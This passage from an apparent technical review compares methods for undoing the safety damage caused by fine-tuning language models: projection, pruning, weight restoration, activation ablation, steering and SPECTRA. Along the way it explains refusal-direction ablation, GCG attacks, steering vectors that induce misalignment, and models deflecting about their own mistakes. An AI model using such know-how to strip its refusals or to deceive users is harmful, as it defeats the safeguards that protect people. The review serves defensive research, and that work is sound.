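In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fine-tuning raised the IFEval score from 73.6% to 83.0% and the harmful-response rate from 2.7% to 60.6%. After the repair, the score was 79.2% and the harmful-response rate was 1.7%. The paper describes this as preserving most of the improvement. The retained gain is 60%, but a developer might not want to give up the other 40%. The repair worked better on Gemma-3-4B-it, where fine-tuning had raised the IFEval score from 76.5% to 84.4% and the harmful-response rate from 2.5% to 48.9%. The repair lowered the harmful-response rate to 1.4% and raised the score further to 85.8%, a retained gain of 117%.

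These results come from single training runs, and any answer without a listed refusal phrase counted as harmful, even if it was useless rather than dangerous. Both repaired models also refused slightly more often than their starting models, and the tests don't show whether they had begun to refuse harmless requests.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call their subspace only a proxy for safety, because V also includes unrelated learning, and they cite work that casts doubt on whether safety behaviour has a subspace of its own. Their formula also shortens the update, sometimes drastically, as in the second invented example. They compared CSULoRA with six other methods, but not with an update scaled down by the same amount. Lee and colleagues included a control matched for size when they tested their Safe LoRA-style projection, and CSULoRA needs one too. If plain scaling did as well on these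 two models, the developer could use interpolation and would not need the pretrained weights, the projectors or the four parts.

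## Pruning or resetting selected weights

Projection rescales an update along directions that each involve thousands of weights. A developer can instead change only the individual weights or LoRA matrices that seem responsible for the harm. Researchers call most of these methods pruning, but the word covers three different operations.

### Zeroing, resetting and removing

Suppose a weight was 0.80 in the aligned starting model and fine-tuning raised it to 0.95. Its entry in the update is 0.15.

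| Operation | New value of this weight | Other weights in the same matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Set the full weight to zero | 0 | Keep their fine-tuned values |
| Set its entry in the update to zero | 0.80 | Keep their fine-tuned values |
| Remove the whole LoRA layer | 0.80 | Return to their starting values |

Setting the full weight to zero moves it more than six times as far as fine-tuning did, to a value that neither model had, and erases whatever it contributed before fine-tuning. Setting the update entry to zero undoes only the fine-tuning. Interpolation with a = 0.5 would move every weight halfway back to its value before fine-tuning (this one to 0.875), whereas resetting moves a few weights all the way back.

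With LoRA, a developer who wants to change single weights must first add the product BA to the original matrix, because changing one number in B or A alters a whole row or column of BA. Removing a LoRA layer only requires deleting the pair of matrices attached to one weight matrix.

### Zeroing the weights that respond to harmful text

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, set full weights to zero after fine-tuning. They choose them with the Wanda score, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a way to make models smaller:

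score of weight j = |wⱼ| · (average of ‖Xⱼ‖ over the examples)

Here Xⱼ is the input that reaches the weight while the model processes an example, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is its overall size. A weight of 0.95 with an input of size 2 scores 1.9, while a weight of −0.30 with an input of size 10 scores 3.0. To shrink a model, developers remove the weights with the lowest scores. Antidote instead calculates the scores on harmful requests paired with harmful answers and sets the highest-scoring share of weights to zero in a single step.

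A weight with a high score has a large effect when the model processes harmful text, but it may affect harmless text just as much. The score also doesn't account for how far fine-tuning moved the weight, so Antidote can delete weights that fine-tuning barely changed.

In the main tests, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B themselves with 5,000 safety examples. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful, and used 2,000 other harmful examples to calculate the scores. The next table shows the results for a model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. To measure harmful answers, they gave the model 1,000 harmful instructions and calculated the share of responses that a moderation model flagged.

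| Share of weights zeroed | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 95.2% |
| 1% | 73.6% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 68.7% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 64.6% | 93.4% |
| 15% | 58.9% | 91.1% |
| 25% | 57.0% | 80.1% |

The paper's default share is 20%, but its main result for this task is identical to the one in the 10% row. Above 15%, accuracy falls steeply and the model becomes only slightly safer.

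A harmful-answer rate of 65% is still very high, but the starting model was not very safe either. One run on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, used a thousandth of the default learning rate, so its model should be close to the starting model. It gave 52.8% harmful answers and solved 4.3% of the problems. Normal fine-tuning raised these figures to 77.8% and 21.9%, and Antidote lowered them to 65.3% and 16.1%. By this estimate, Antidote removed half of the added harm and kept 67% of the arithmetic gain. That is only modestly better than randomly sending half of all requests to the starting model and half to the fine-tuned one, which would remove the same share of the harm and keep 50% of the gain. When the sentiment data contained no harmful examples, pruning did not reduce the harmful-answer rate, which was 52.3% before and 52.9% after.

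Huang and colleagues also tested whether the scores have to come from harmful examples. They averaged the results over four levels of contamination in the fine-tuning data. The pruned models gave 67.4% harmful answers with scores from harmful examples, 68.0% with scores from the fine-tuning data, and 68.5% with scores from only the benign part of that data, which was film reviews. They conclude that harmful examples are necessary, but the largest difference is only 1.1 percentage points. Evidently, much the same weights score highest on harmful text and on film reviews.

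Another test used no examples and zeroed the largest weights instead. The model then gave harmful answers 72.1% of the time, compared with 69.3% when 1,000 harmful examples were used. If the unpruned model was the one in the table, at 79.4%, removing large weights accounts for about 7 points of the 10-point drop. Antidote therefore seems to work mainly by removing weights that matter for all kinds of text, which would explain why the model loses a third of its gain in arithmetic.

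### Removing whole LoRA layers

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, delete the LoRA layers that seem furthest from the safety subspace. They use Safe LoRA's exact projection, P, to measure how much of each layer's update lies outside the subspace:

d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖

They convert this distance into a score called E-DIEM:

E-DIEM = (s_max − s_min) / IQR · (d − average d)

The terms s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest possible distances, and IQR is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the distances. Ao and colleagues present the score as better suited to very large matrices. But if these terms are the same for every layer, as the definitions imply, the formula only shifts and stretches the scale, leaving the order of the layers unchanged. Since the method removes the ten highest-scoring layers, it would remove the same ones using the plain distance.

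Selecting updates by distance, as Ao and colleagues' rule does, gives different results from using the cosine, as Safe LoRA does, because distance grows with the length of the update. In two dimensions, with the first as the safety direction, an update of (4, 3) has a distance of 3 and a cosine of 0.8, and an update of (0.5, 1) has a distance of 1 and a cosine of 0.45. Ao and colleagues' rule would remove the first update, while Safe LoRA would edit the second. In Llama-2, the distance rule picked layers throughout the network, whereas the cosine rule picked mostly layers near the beginning and end.

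The distances may be unreliable. With the exact projection, a square, invertible matrix should give a distance of zero, so the ranking may depend on how the software computes the inverse.

The method nevertheless did well in the paper's tests, which used chat models fine-tuned on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The fine-tuning applied LoRA to four attention matrices in each block of the network. The harmful-response rate is the share of answers that contain none of the listed refusal phrases, and the retained gains are calculated from the summary scores.

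| Model | Summary score: start / fine-tuned / pruned | Harmful responses: start / fine-tuned / pruned | Retained gain | Harmful responses with Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.9 / 31.0 / 30.9 | 5.2% / 25.3% / 6.9% | 98% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.7 / 30.9 / 31.1 | 6.2% / 22.5% / 5.7% | 102% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.4 / 35.4 / 37.8 | 6.6% / 23.5% / 8.9% | 128% | 9.4% |
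| Gemma-7B-it | 23.6 / 32.6 / 34.3 | 9.3% / 70.5% / 25.6% | 119% | 33.6% |

These results contrast with the poor performance of Euclidean distance in *SafeMERGE*. The tasks and edits differ, but distance is clearly not a reliable guide everywhere.

In a second version of the method, Ao and colleagues replaced the ten selected layers with their projections instead of deleting them. If projection preserved a useful part of the update, this version should have kept more of the skill. Its summary score was slightly higher than the pruned model's for Llama-2 but lower for the other three models. The two versions' harmful-response rates were within one percentage point of each other in all the Llama models. These results support the suspicion that projection, as researchers have implemented it, does little more than delete the selected updates.

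The evidence for choosing ten layers is weaker. In Llama-2, removing 5, 10, 15 and 20 layers left harmful-response rates of 7.9%, 6.9%, 7.6% and 8.6%. Removing every layer would return the rate to the starting model's 5.2%, so the rise after ten layers may well be noise. If it is, the small lead over Safe LoRA on the Llama models could be noise too. The paper also contains at least one error, since it reports an average harmfulness score of 0.79 on a scale that starts at 1.

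### Restoring weights a few at a time

In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reset entries of the fine-tuning update instead of zeroing full weights. They choose the entries by their effect on the model's activations.

First they run 256 harmful prompts through the aligned starting model and average the activations of the last token in one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. They call this average the harmful direction. They do the same for the fine-tuned model and calculate the cosine between the two averages. The repair tries to bring the cosine back to 1 in repeated rounds:

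1. Calculate how a small change in each weight, up to the chosen layer, would affect the cosine.
2. Keep only the weights for which a step toward the starting value would raise the cosine.
3. Take the 0.2% of these with the strongest effect and copy their values from the starting model.

In the example above, the weight of 0.95 would be a candidate only if lowering it raised the cosine. If raising it would help instead, the method does not change it, because the only values allowed are 0.80 and 0.95. The method runs for at most 20 rounds and restores at most 4% of the weights.

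A rollback step protects the skill learned in fine-tuning. The developer runs five trial rounds and tests the model on its task. If the score has dropped by more than 5%, the repair starts again, this time returning 20% of the restored weights to their fine-tuned values at the end of each round. The method picks the weights whose return brings the average activations on harmless task prompts closest to the fine-tuned model's. As a final safeguard, if the task score falls by more than 5%, the repair stops and the model goes back to its state after the previous round.

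Yang and colleagues tested this on 125 fine-tuned models, combining five chat models, five tasks and five amounts of harmful data, from none to 1,500 examples. The repair lowered the average harmful-answer rate on 700 questions from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task scores fell by an average of 2.9%, measured relative to the whole score. The next table gives the gains retained on dialogue summaries, where the starting models already had some skill, when the training data included 1,500 harmful examples.

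| Model | Summary score: start / fine-tuned / repaired | Harmful answers: start / fine-tuned / repaired | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 27.5 / 50.0 / 47.8 | 4.6% / 62.9% / 1.1% | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.4 / 50.7 / 50.1 | 0.0% / 40.6% / 0.3% | 98% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 27.0 / 52.8 / 51.5 | 0.0% / 57.1% / 0.4% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.5 / 54.5 / 52.2 | 11.7% / 54.6% / 6.4% | 91% |

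Nine of the 125 repairs triggered the rollback, which improved the task score in eight of them and changed the harmful-answer rate by less than 2.5 points. For example, a Llama-2-13B model that translates English into shell commands lost 2.7% of its score with rollback and 4.5% without it.

Gemma and Mistral gave fewer harmful answers after the repair than before fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues explain that the repair also pushes activations on benign prompts toward the harmful direction, which they count as a gain in alignment. But this shift would also be expected in a model that mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones. In all five models, activations on harmful and benign prompts were more alike after the repair than in the starting model. In Mistral, the cosine similarity between them rose from 0.81 to 0.92. Task tests such as writing database queries would not reveal whether a model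 had begun to refuse ordinary questions.

Yang and colleagues also compared restoring weights with adding corrective data. For one task, telling human-written abstracts from AI-polished ones, they added as many refusals to the training set as there were harmful examples. When the refusals came from the same source as the harmful examples, harmful answers fell from 56% to 7%, averaged over the five models, with no loss of task accuracy. Restoring weights reduced harmful answers to 3% but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. When the refusals came from a different source, the rate of harmful answers was 13%, compared with 2% after restoring weights. Restoring weights therefore has a clear advantage when a developer doesn't know what the harmful data looked like, but otherwise adding refusals preserves more task accuracy.

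The paper's reviewers at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy valued the range of models and attacks it covers. Their one noted concern was limited novelty, because the method relies mostly on existing techniques for steering activations.

### Do harm and skill depend on different weights?

All three methods assume that the weights that cause the harm are not also important for the skill. Antidote's results are evidence against this assumption, at least for weights chosen by the Wanda score. Yang and colleagues' results support it, since restoring at most 4% of the weights removed nearly all the harm and little of the skill.

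The most careful test comes from Orgad and colleagues, who used a more specific score when they searched for the weights behind harmful answers. For each weight, they estimated how much less probable a harmful answer would become if the weight were zero:

increase in loss ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

L is the negative log-probability of the answer, so it rises as the answer becomes less likely. The method also calculated a similar score for each weight on ordinary instructions and spared any weight that scored high on them. Antidote does not exempt weights in this way.

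This left only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights to zero, whereas Antidote zeroed 10% in its main test. Under a strong attack that disabled refusals, zeroing them still reduced the harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zeroing the same number of random weights of similar size did not have this effect. The harmful weights barely overlapped with those the models used for trivia questions. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, they could not separate it from other abilities.

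Pruning did not perfectly separate harmful answers from general ability. Scores for following instructions fell the most, partly because the pruned models refused too readily. The models also refused harmless questions about money more often. The separation also depended on safety training. In pretrained models, pruning mostly reduced harmful answers only when it also reduced general ability. In the OLMo-3-7B series, which has published checkpoints from every stage of training, a separation that went beyond refusals appeared only after the model had been trained to prefer aligned answers to misaligned ones.

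These experiments were on aligned models and measured abilities the models already had. A developer repairing a fine-tuned model needs to know whether the weights behind harmful behavior are separate from those behind the new skill. The two may be more entangled if the model learned both from the same data. To test this with Orgad and colleagues' method, the developer could calculate the scores on the fine-tuned model, use examples of the taught task as the protected set, and check whether enough harmful weights remain after excluding those important to the task.

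## Ablating misalignment directions in the activations

Pruning requires a developer to find the weights that cause the harm. That may be unnecessary if those weights all push the model's activations in the same direction. The developer can then find that direction and remove it from the residual stream while the model runs, which researchers call ablation. Ablation doesn't change the weights, so the developer can switch the repair off at any time.

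### Finding the direction

The usual method compares two sets of answers, one misaligned and one aligned. A fine-tuned model that misbehaves some of the time supplies both, and a second model can sort them. The developer runs the answers through the model, records the residual stream at one layer, and averages the vectors over the answer tokens in each set. The direction is the difference between the two averages, divided by its own length:

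r = (m_bad − m_good) / ‖m_bad − m_good‖

Suppose each token had only two activation values, which averaged (4, 5) for the misaligned answers and (1, 1) for the aligned ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives r = (0.6, 0.8).

This requires no training, but it requires examples of the misbehaviour, so a developer whose model misbehaves only in response to an unknown cue has no misaligned answers to average. The difference also includes anything else that distinguishes the two sets. If the misaligned answers mention money more often, r will point partly toward money. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use such directions to trace misalignment through a model, and warn that the directions may also reflect the content or style of the answers.

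Another method runs the same prompts through the fine-tuned model and the aligned starting model, then averages the difference between their activations. This requires no misaligned answers, but the average includes everything that fine-tuning changed, including the skill it taught. Subtracting that average could therefore weaken the skill along with the misbehaviour.

### Removing a direction or pushing against it

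For a unit vector r, ablation replaces each activation x with

x − r (r · x)

The dot product r · x measures how far x extends along r. Steering instead adds the same vector to every activation:

x + c · r

A negative c pushes the activations away from misalignment. The next table shows the results of both operations on three activations, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and c = −2.

| Activation x | r · x | After ablation | After steering | r · x after steering |
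|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | (−1.6, 1.2) | (−2.2, 0.4) | −1 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 |

Ablation sets every activation's component along r to zero, so it doesn't change an activation whose component is already zero. The steering vector happens to be the right size for the first activation but overshoots on the other two. A developer who steers therefore has to choose a strength, and steering too strongly can garble the model's text.

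Ablation has no strength parameter to tune, but it sets the activations' component along r to zero, which may not be the normal value in an aligned model. In the invented example above, the aligned answers average 1.4 along r, so ablation would push the activations past the aligned level.

### Writing an ablation into the weights

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the paper in which Arditi and colleagues disabled refusals, shows how to make an ablation permanent. Everything in the residual stream comes from a known set of matrices. These are the embedding matrices, which turn tokens (and in some models their positions) into vectors, and the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers. If none of them can write along r, the residual stream never contains any of it. The developer changes each of these matrices to

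W_new = W − r rᵀ W

This ablates every column of W. The columns in the table, (2, 1) and (−1, 2), become (0.8, −0.6) and (−1.6, 1.2). The output is a weighted sum of these columns, so it has no component along r, whatever the input. Some layers also add a fixed vector, called a bias, to their output, and the developer has to ablate that too.

Editing the weights has exactly the same effect as ablating r during every run, but only if the developer removes the same direction at every layer. If the direction differed between layers, each ablation would also have to remove what earlier layers had added, and editing a layer's own matrices can't do that. Steering is easier to build into the weights, since adding a fixed vector is the same as adding a bias.

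### Near-complete suppression in Qwen2.5-14B

In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues tested ablation on copies of Qwen2.5-14B they had fine-tuned on bad advice. One copy was trained on bad medical advice using only nine rank-1 LoRA adapters, and 11.25% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. They calculated a misalignment direction for each of its 48 layers. Removing each layer's own direction lowered the misalignment rate to 0%, and removing a single direction lowered it to 1%. To write the repair into the weights, a developer would have to use the single direction.

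Ablating a direction from the medical model also cut the misalignment rate from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model that had learned to recommend extreme sports through 336 larger adapters. Different kinds of bad advice therefore seem to change the activations in similar ways, and a developer could perhaps extract a direction once and reuse it on later fine-tunes of the same starting model. Soligo and colleagues also added a misalignment direction to the original chat model at a single layer, which made up to 50% of its answers misaligned, so the direction helps to cause the misbehaviour.

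Reusing a direction across different starting models is less promising. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering with a mean-difference direction suppressed misbehaviour in four model families fine-tuned on insecure code. Directions translated from one family to another changed behaviour in 6 of 12 combinations, but the effect was not specific to the translated direction, so the researchers do not yet recommend this method as a repair.

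Even within Qwen2.5-14B, misalignment can arise in more than one way. Soligo and colleagues trained a version with a single rank-1 adapter, which can only add varying amounts of one fixed vector to the residual stream. They expected this vector to resemble the misalignment direction, but the two were almost at right angles, with a cosine of only 0.04.

They have evidence for two explanations. The first is that the adapter's vector contains a small amount of the misalignment direction along with a lot of noise. Removing that component from the adapter reduced misalignment by 30%, even though a cosine of 0.04 implies that the removal shortened the vector by less than 0.1%. The second is that later layers respond to both vectors in similar ways. The changes the two vectors caused downstream had a cosine of 0.42, well above the level for random vectors.

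Removing the direction from the whole residual stream at the adapter's layer reduced misalignment by 76%, much more than removing it from the adapter alone. The layers before the adapter are identical to those of the original model, so this ablation must also have removed something the original model computes. A follow-up experiment could check whether what was removed is useful. Removing the direction at every layer reduced misalignment by 98%, which suggests that later layers can add the direction back.

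These are the most complete repairs of emergent misalignment by ablation, but they provide little evidence about side effects. Only coherent answers counted as misaligned, so damage to the model's language would also have lowered the measured misalignment rate, and the models had no benign skill to retain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies a similar projection throughout fine-tuning, which prevents broad misalignment instead of repairing it.

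### Steering GPT-4o with readable features

A mean difference doesn't show what it represents, so Wang and colleagues looked for directions with a clearer meaning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers can get an idea of what the feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The dictionary for the middle layer of GPT-4o had 2.1 million features.

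The researchers narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on their 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 that had increased the most.
2. They added each of these to the activations of the original GPT-4o to see which ones made it misaligned.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect and subtracted them from the activations of the misaligned models.

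Subtracting these features suppressed the misalignment. The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the others relate to sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues think the pretrained model learned these characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them because such characters would plausibly give it.

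For each feature, they used the strongest push that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. That limit is reasonable in an experiment about causes, but few companies would accept a customer assistant that gives incoherent answers 10% of the time. They also selected and tested the features on the same questions, so the best results may be too favourable.

A developer would probably have to subtract several features, because no single feature reproduced the fine-tuned models' pattern of misbehaviour. For example, adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce its accuracy, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy.

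### Restoring what fine-tuning weakened

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell the most. Many of the features that could repair the misaligned models relate to answering questions or giving advice.

The feature that had decreased the most worked best. The researchers call it the "assistant persona" feature. The texts that typically activate it are plain, instructive explanations, and in conversations it is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Adding it back lowered both the misalignment rate and the share of incoherent answers to less than 1% in all their misaligned models. Adding any of the other repairing features made the answers less coherent.

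This worked better than subtracting the toxic persona, although the evidence comes from a single model family and a short set of questions. The repair may also remove part of the new style from a model fine-tuned to write fiction or speak in a playful brand voice, an effect those questions don't reveal. When the researchers had another model compare answers steered in each direction, it described those with more of the feature as "clear, neutral, practical advice" and those with less as "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

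Many of the repairing features had little effect when the researchers subtracted them from the original GPT-4o. They conclude that the misaligned persona features drive misbehaviour, while the assistant features protect against it. If so, a developer could suppress the persona features, restore the assistant features, or both.

Ablating a protective direction can increase misalignment. *Intrinsic Guardrails*, by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, studies persona vectors, directions that represent character traits such as sycophancy or evil. Removing the "Evil" vector raised misalignment above 40% and amplifying it lowered misalignment below 3%, the opposite of what its name suggests.

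One possible explanation is that aligned activations average far from zero along the direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they average −7 and misaligned ones average −2. The direction still points from aligned to misaligned, but ablation moves the misaligned activations from −2 to 0, further from the aligned average. If amplifying means multiplying the existing component, tripling it would give −6, close to the aligned average. This would account for both results, but other explanations are possible. A developer can avoid the problem by measuring the aligned starting model's average along the direction before deciding whether to ablate the direction, subtract it or add it.

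Aneja and colleagues also report that vectors they extracted from the aligned model worked on its misaligned fine-tunes. If this holds widely, the developer can prepare the repair in advance, without examples of the fine-tuned model's misbehaviour.

### Partial recovery in Llama-3.3-70B

A test on a larger model gave a weaker result. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, extracted an honesty direction from the aligned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model 50 scenarios in which it had made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asked about the mistake. One version of the system prompt told the model to report truthfully, and the other told it to deflect. They then used a simple classifier to find the direction that best separated the honest answers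 from the dishonest ones, and the boundary between them.

Their two new methods change a token's activation only if it falls on the dishonest side of the boundary. The target method moves it to a fixed point on the honest side. The mirror method reflects it across the boundary, so if the boundary is at 2, an activation at 1 moves to 3. In practice, they used much stronger settings. The target method's fixed point was 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer, and the mirror method would move the activation in the example from 1 to 9 instead of 3.

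They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and applied the same direction. The MMLU scores in the last column come from the original model with the same steering and measure the loss of general knowledge.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score | Honest answers on MASK | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned starting model | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% | 82.2 |
| Fine-tuned on risky advice | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% | – |
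| Fine-tuned, target method | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% | 65.8 |
| Fine-tuned, mirror method | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% | 78.9 |

Both methods made the fine-tuned model more honest than the starting model had been on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Yet they removed only 41% and 49% of the misalignment, probably because honesty is only part of alignment. A model can be sincere when it recommends a reckless investment, for example. The experiment therefore shows that an honesty direction from the aligned model can't replace a direction for misalignment itself, but it doesn't show that ablation fails on large models.

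The loss of general ability is a more serious problem. The target method lowered MMLU scores by 16 points, and steering every token by a fixed amount lowered them by about 13. Herbster and colleagues found that in Llama, activations for ordinary exam questions often fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the target method changed activations that needed no correction. The mirror method moves each activation in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so it barely changes borderline ones, and it lowered scores by only 3 points.

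*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that steering also gave only a moderate improvement in a model that handles both images and text, and that retraining on harmless data worked better.

### Replacing the output of a few attention heads

It may be possible to find the parts of a model that produce its misalignment direction. Haseeb and Tahir looked for them among the attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Then they copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original's activations toward the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction.

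The researchers tested 368 heads in each model and kept the five with the largest effect. Three of the five were the same in all three models. They then did the reverse, replacing the outputs of the five heads in each fine-tuned model with those of the same heads in the original. For comparison, they also replaced the outputs of other heads chosen at random from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads |
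|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replacement did not make the answers less coherent, and it changed the scores on 30 arithmetic questions by at most one answer. Judging by the control with random heads, about a third of the improvement in the medical model might have come from replacing any five heads. Replacing random heads did not help the other two models.

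The main weakness is that the test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. Haseeb and Tahir also used responses from the medical model to find the heads in all three models, and trained each model only once. As a repair, the method is cumbersome because the original model has to run alongside the fine-tuned one to supply the replacement outputs. Resetting the weights of those heads would be simpler but might give a different result, because the heads in the fine-tuned model also receive different inputs.

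### Steering can create misalignment

A vector that repairs one model can damage another. Cao and colleagues calculated the difference between the activations of a model fine-tuned on insecure code and those of its aligned starting model on the same prompts, then added this difference to the aligned model. In all six open models they tested, the steered model answered more harmful requests than either the original or the fine-tuned model. The steered models lost refusals, as the fine-tuned models had, even though the vector came only from coding data.

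The steered models' harmful answers also contained less stray code than the fine-tuned models' did, which might make them more usable. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not have a comparable effect, so the effect depended on the insecure content and not on steering alone.

However, Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which other vectors, even random ones, weakened refusals, and vectors that enforced an output format such as JSON made models easier to attack. A developer who steers a model away from emergent misalignment therefore has to repeat the tests for refusal loss with steering switched on, because testing the weights alone would miss these effects.

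The experiments also show that a low rate of harmful answers can be misleading. In Qwen3.5-27B, the share of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at a steering strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 0% at 5. The drop to 0% didn't mean the model had become safe again, because at that strength the average coherence score was 4 out of 100 and only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. A repair that pushes too hard in the other direction could also bring the rate to 0% by making the model incoherent.

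### Writing refusals back into the weights

When fine-tuning has made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, the developer wants to strengthen a direction instead of removing it. SPECTRA, the method in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, strengthens the refusal direction from the aligned starting model.

To find the direction, the researchers subtract the aligned model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. They do this at several layers and token positions and test each candidate. A good candidate stops the model refusing harmful requests when they remove it, and makes the model refuse harmless requests when they add it. They then edit the attention and feed-forward output matrices in one layer of the fine-tuned model:

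W_new = W + α · r rᵀ Π W

The matrix Π keeps only the part of the output that lies along the directions most active on harmful prompts. For a unit vector r, leaving out Π and setting α to −1 would give the ablation formula, so SPECTRA is ablation in reverse with a filter. If the original output is h, the new output is

h + α · (r · Πh) · r

In an invented example where α is 0.5, the edit pushes the output 2 units toward refusal for a harmful prompt with r · Πh of 4, but only 0.2 units for a harmless prompt with r · Πh of 0.4. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) proposes a simpler edit that adds a small push toward safety without this filter, so it is less able to treat the two kinds of prompt differently.

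SPECTRA amplifies whatever refusal signal the fine-tuned model still has, so it would do nothing if the signal were zero and would push the model further from refusing if the signal were negative. It therefore fits Guo and colleagues' account, in which a damaged model still detects harmful requests but no longer acts on that detection. In a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the signal at the edited layer had fallen by about a quarter. Almost all of the decrease came from changes in earlier layers, which SPECTRA compensates for but does not reverse.

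The aligned model's direction also worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. The researchers tested both on the medical Llama against GCG, an attack that adds automatically generated text to a harmful request. Without a repair, 31% of attacks succeeded. An unfiltered edit lowered this to 25% with the fine-tuned model's direction and to 4% with the aligned model's. The aligned direction responded much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones at the last token before the answer, where the model starts computing its response.

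The next table shows results for five public models that other developers fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it. The domain requests are harmful requests about medicine, law or finance. The skill scores come from MedMCQA for medicine, a hearsay test for law and FinanceBench for finance.

| Model | Harmful answers to domain requests: before / after | Successful GCG attacks: before / after | Skill score: before / after |
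|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 28.8% / 11.6% | 31% / 6% | 41.7 / 41.7 |
| Llama-2, law | 17.0% / 6.5% | 66% / 43% | 65.2 / 63.0 |
| Llama-2, finance | 8.5% / 7.1% | 62% / 47% | 66.7 / 70.0 |
| Gemma-2, medical | 20.0% / 5.4% | 36% / 0% | 52.5 / 52.5 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 71.8% / 7.0% | 66% / 1% | 68.0 / 66.7 |

The skills survived almost unchanged, although calculating retained gain would also require the starting models' scores. The safety results depended heavily on the model. The finance version of Gemma improved greatly, while the finance version of Llama improved on GCG but hardly at all on harmful requests about finance. The three Llama models already refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests before the repair, so SPECTRA had no such refusals to restore. It mainly made these models more resistant to attacks and to harmful requests in their own fields.

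The repair greatly improved the finance version of Gemma but made some other results worse. The model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 91 to 86, and the success rate of one of the other attacks rose from 8% to 10%.

The researchers also measured false refusals, which most tests of these repairs leave out, by giving each model 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions before and after the repair. SPECTRA raised the refusal rate by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The simpler edit from *Turning the Spell Around* raised it by 7.5 points, and SafeMERGE, which merges selected layers with a safe model, raised it by 15. SafeMERGE's low rates of unsafe answers may therefore be partly due to excessive refusal.

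The comparison probably makes SPECTRA look better than it is, because the researchers tuned its strength and filter size separately for each model. One competing method, which adds a refusal vector to the activations, raised false refusals by 94 points. At that setting the model refuses nearly everything, so adding a smaller vector would have been a fairer test.

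## Whether the damage can be separated from the learned skill

Most of the selective edits described so far depend on the same argument:

1. The damage to safety lies in particular directions or weights, which a developer can find.
2. The skill that fine-tuning taught does not depend on those directions or weights.
3. Removing them therefore restores safety and keeps the skill.

Suppose the update is the sum of a skill part S and a damage part D, and the matrix P projects onto the directions the developer wants to remove. The repair leaves

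(I − P)(S + D) = (I − P)S + (I − P)D

If all of D lies along those directions, the last term is zero and no damage remains. If none of S lies along them, (I − P)S equals S and the whole skill remains.

Removing D's direction preserves most of S when the two overlap moderately. If S and D each point in a single direction and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, 87% of the length of S remains. At a cosine of 0.9, only 44% remains. The argument therefore holds without perfect separation, but like task arithmetic, it assumes that the effects of the two parts add up.

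### Where the damage lies

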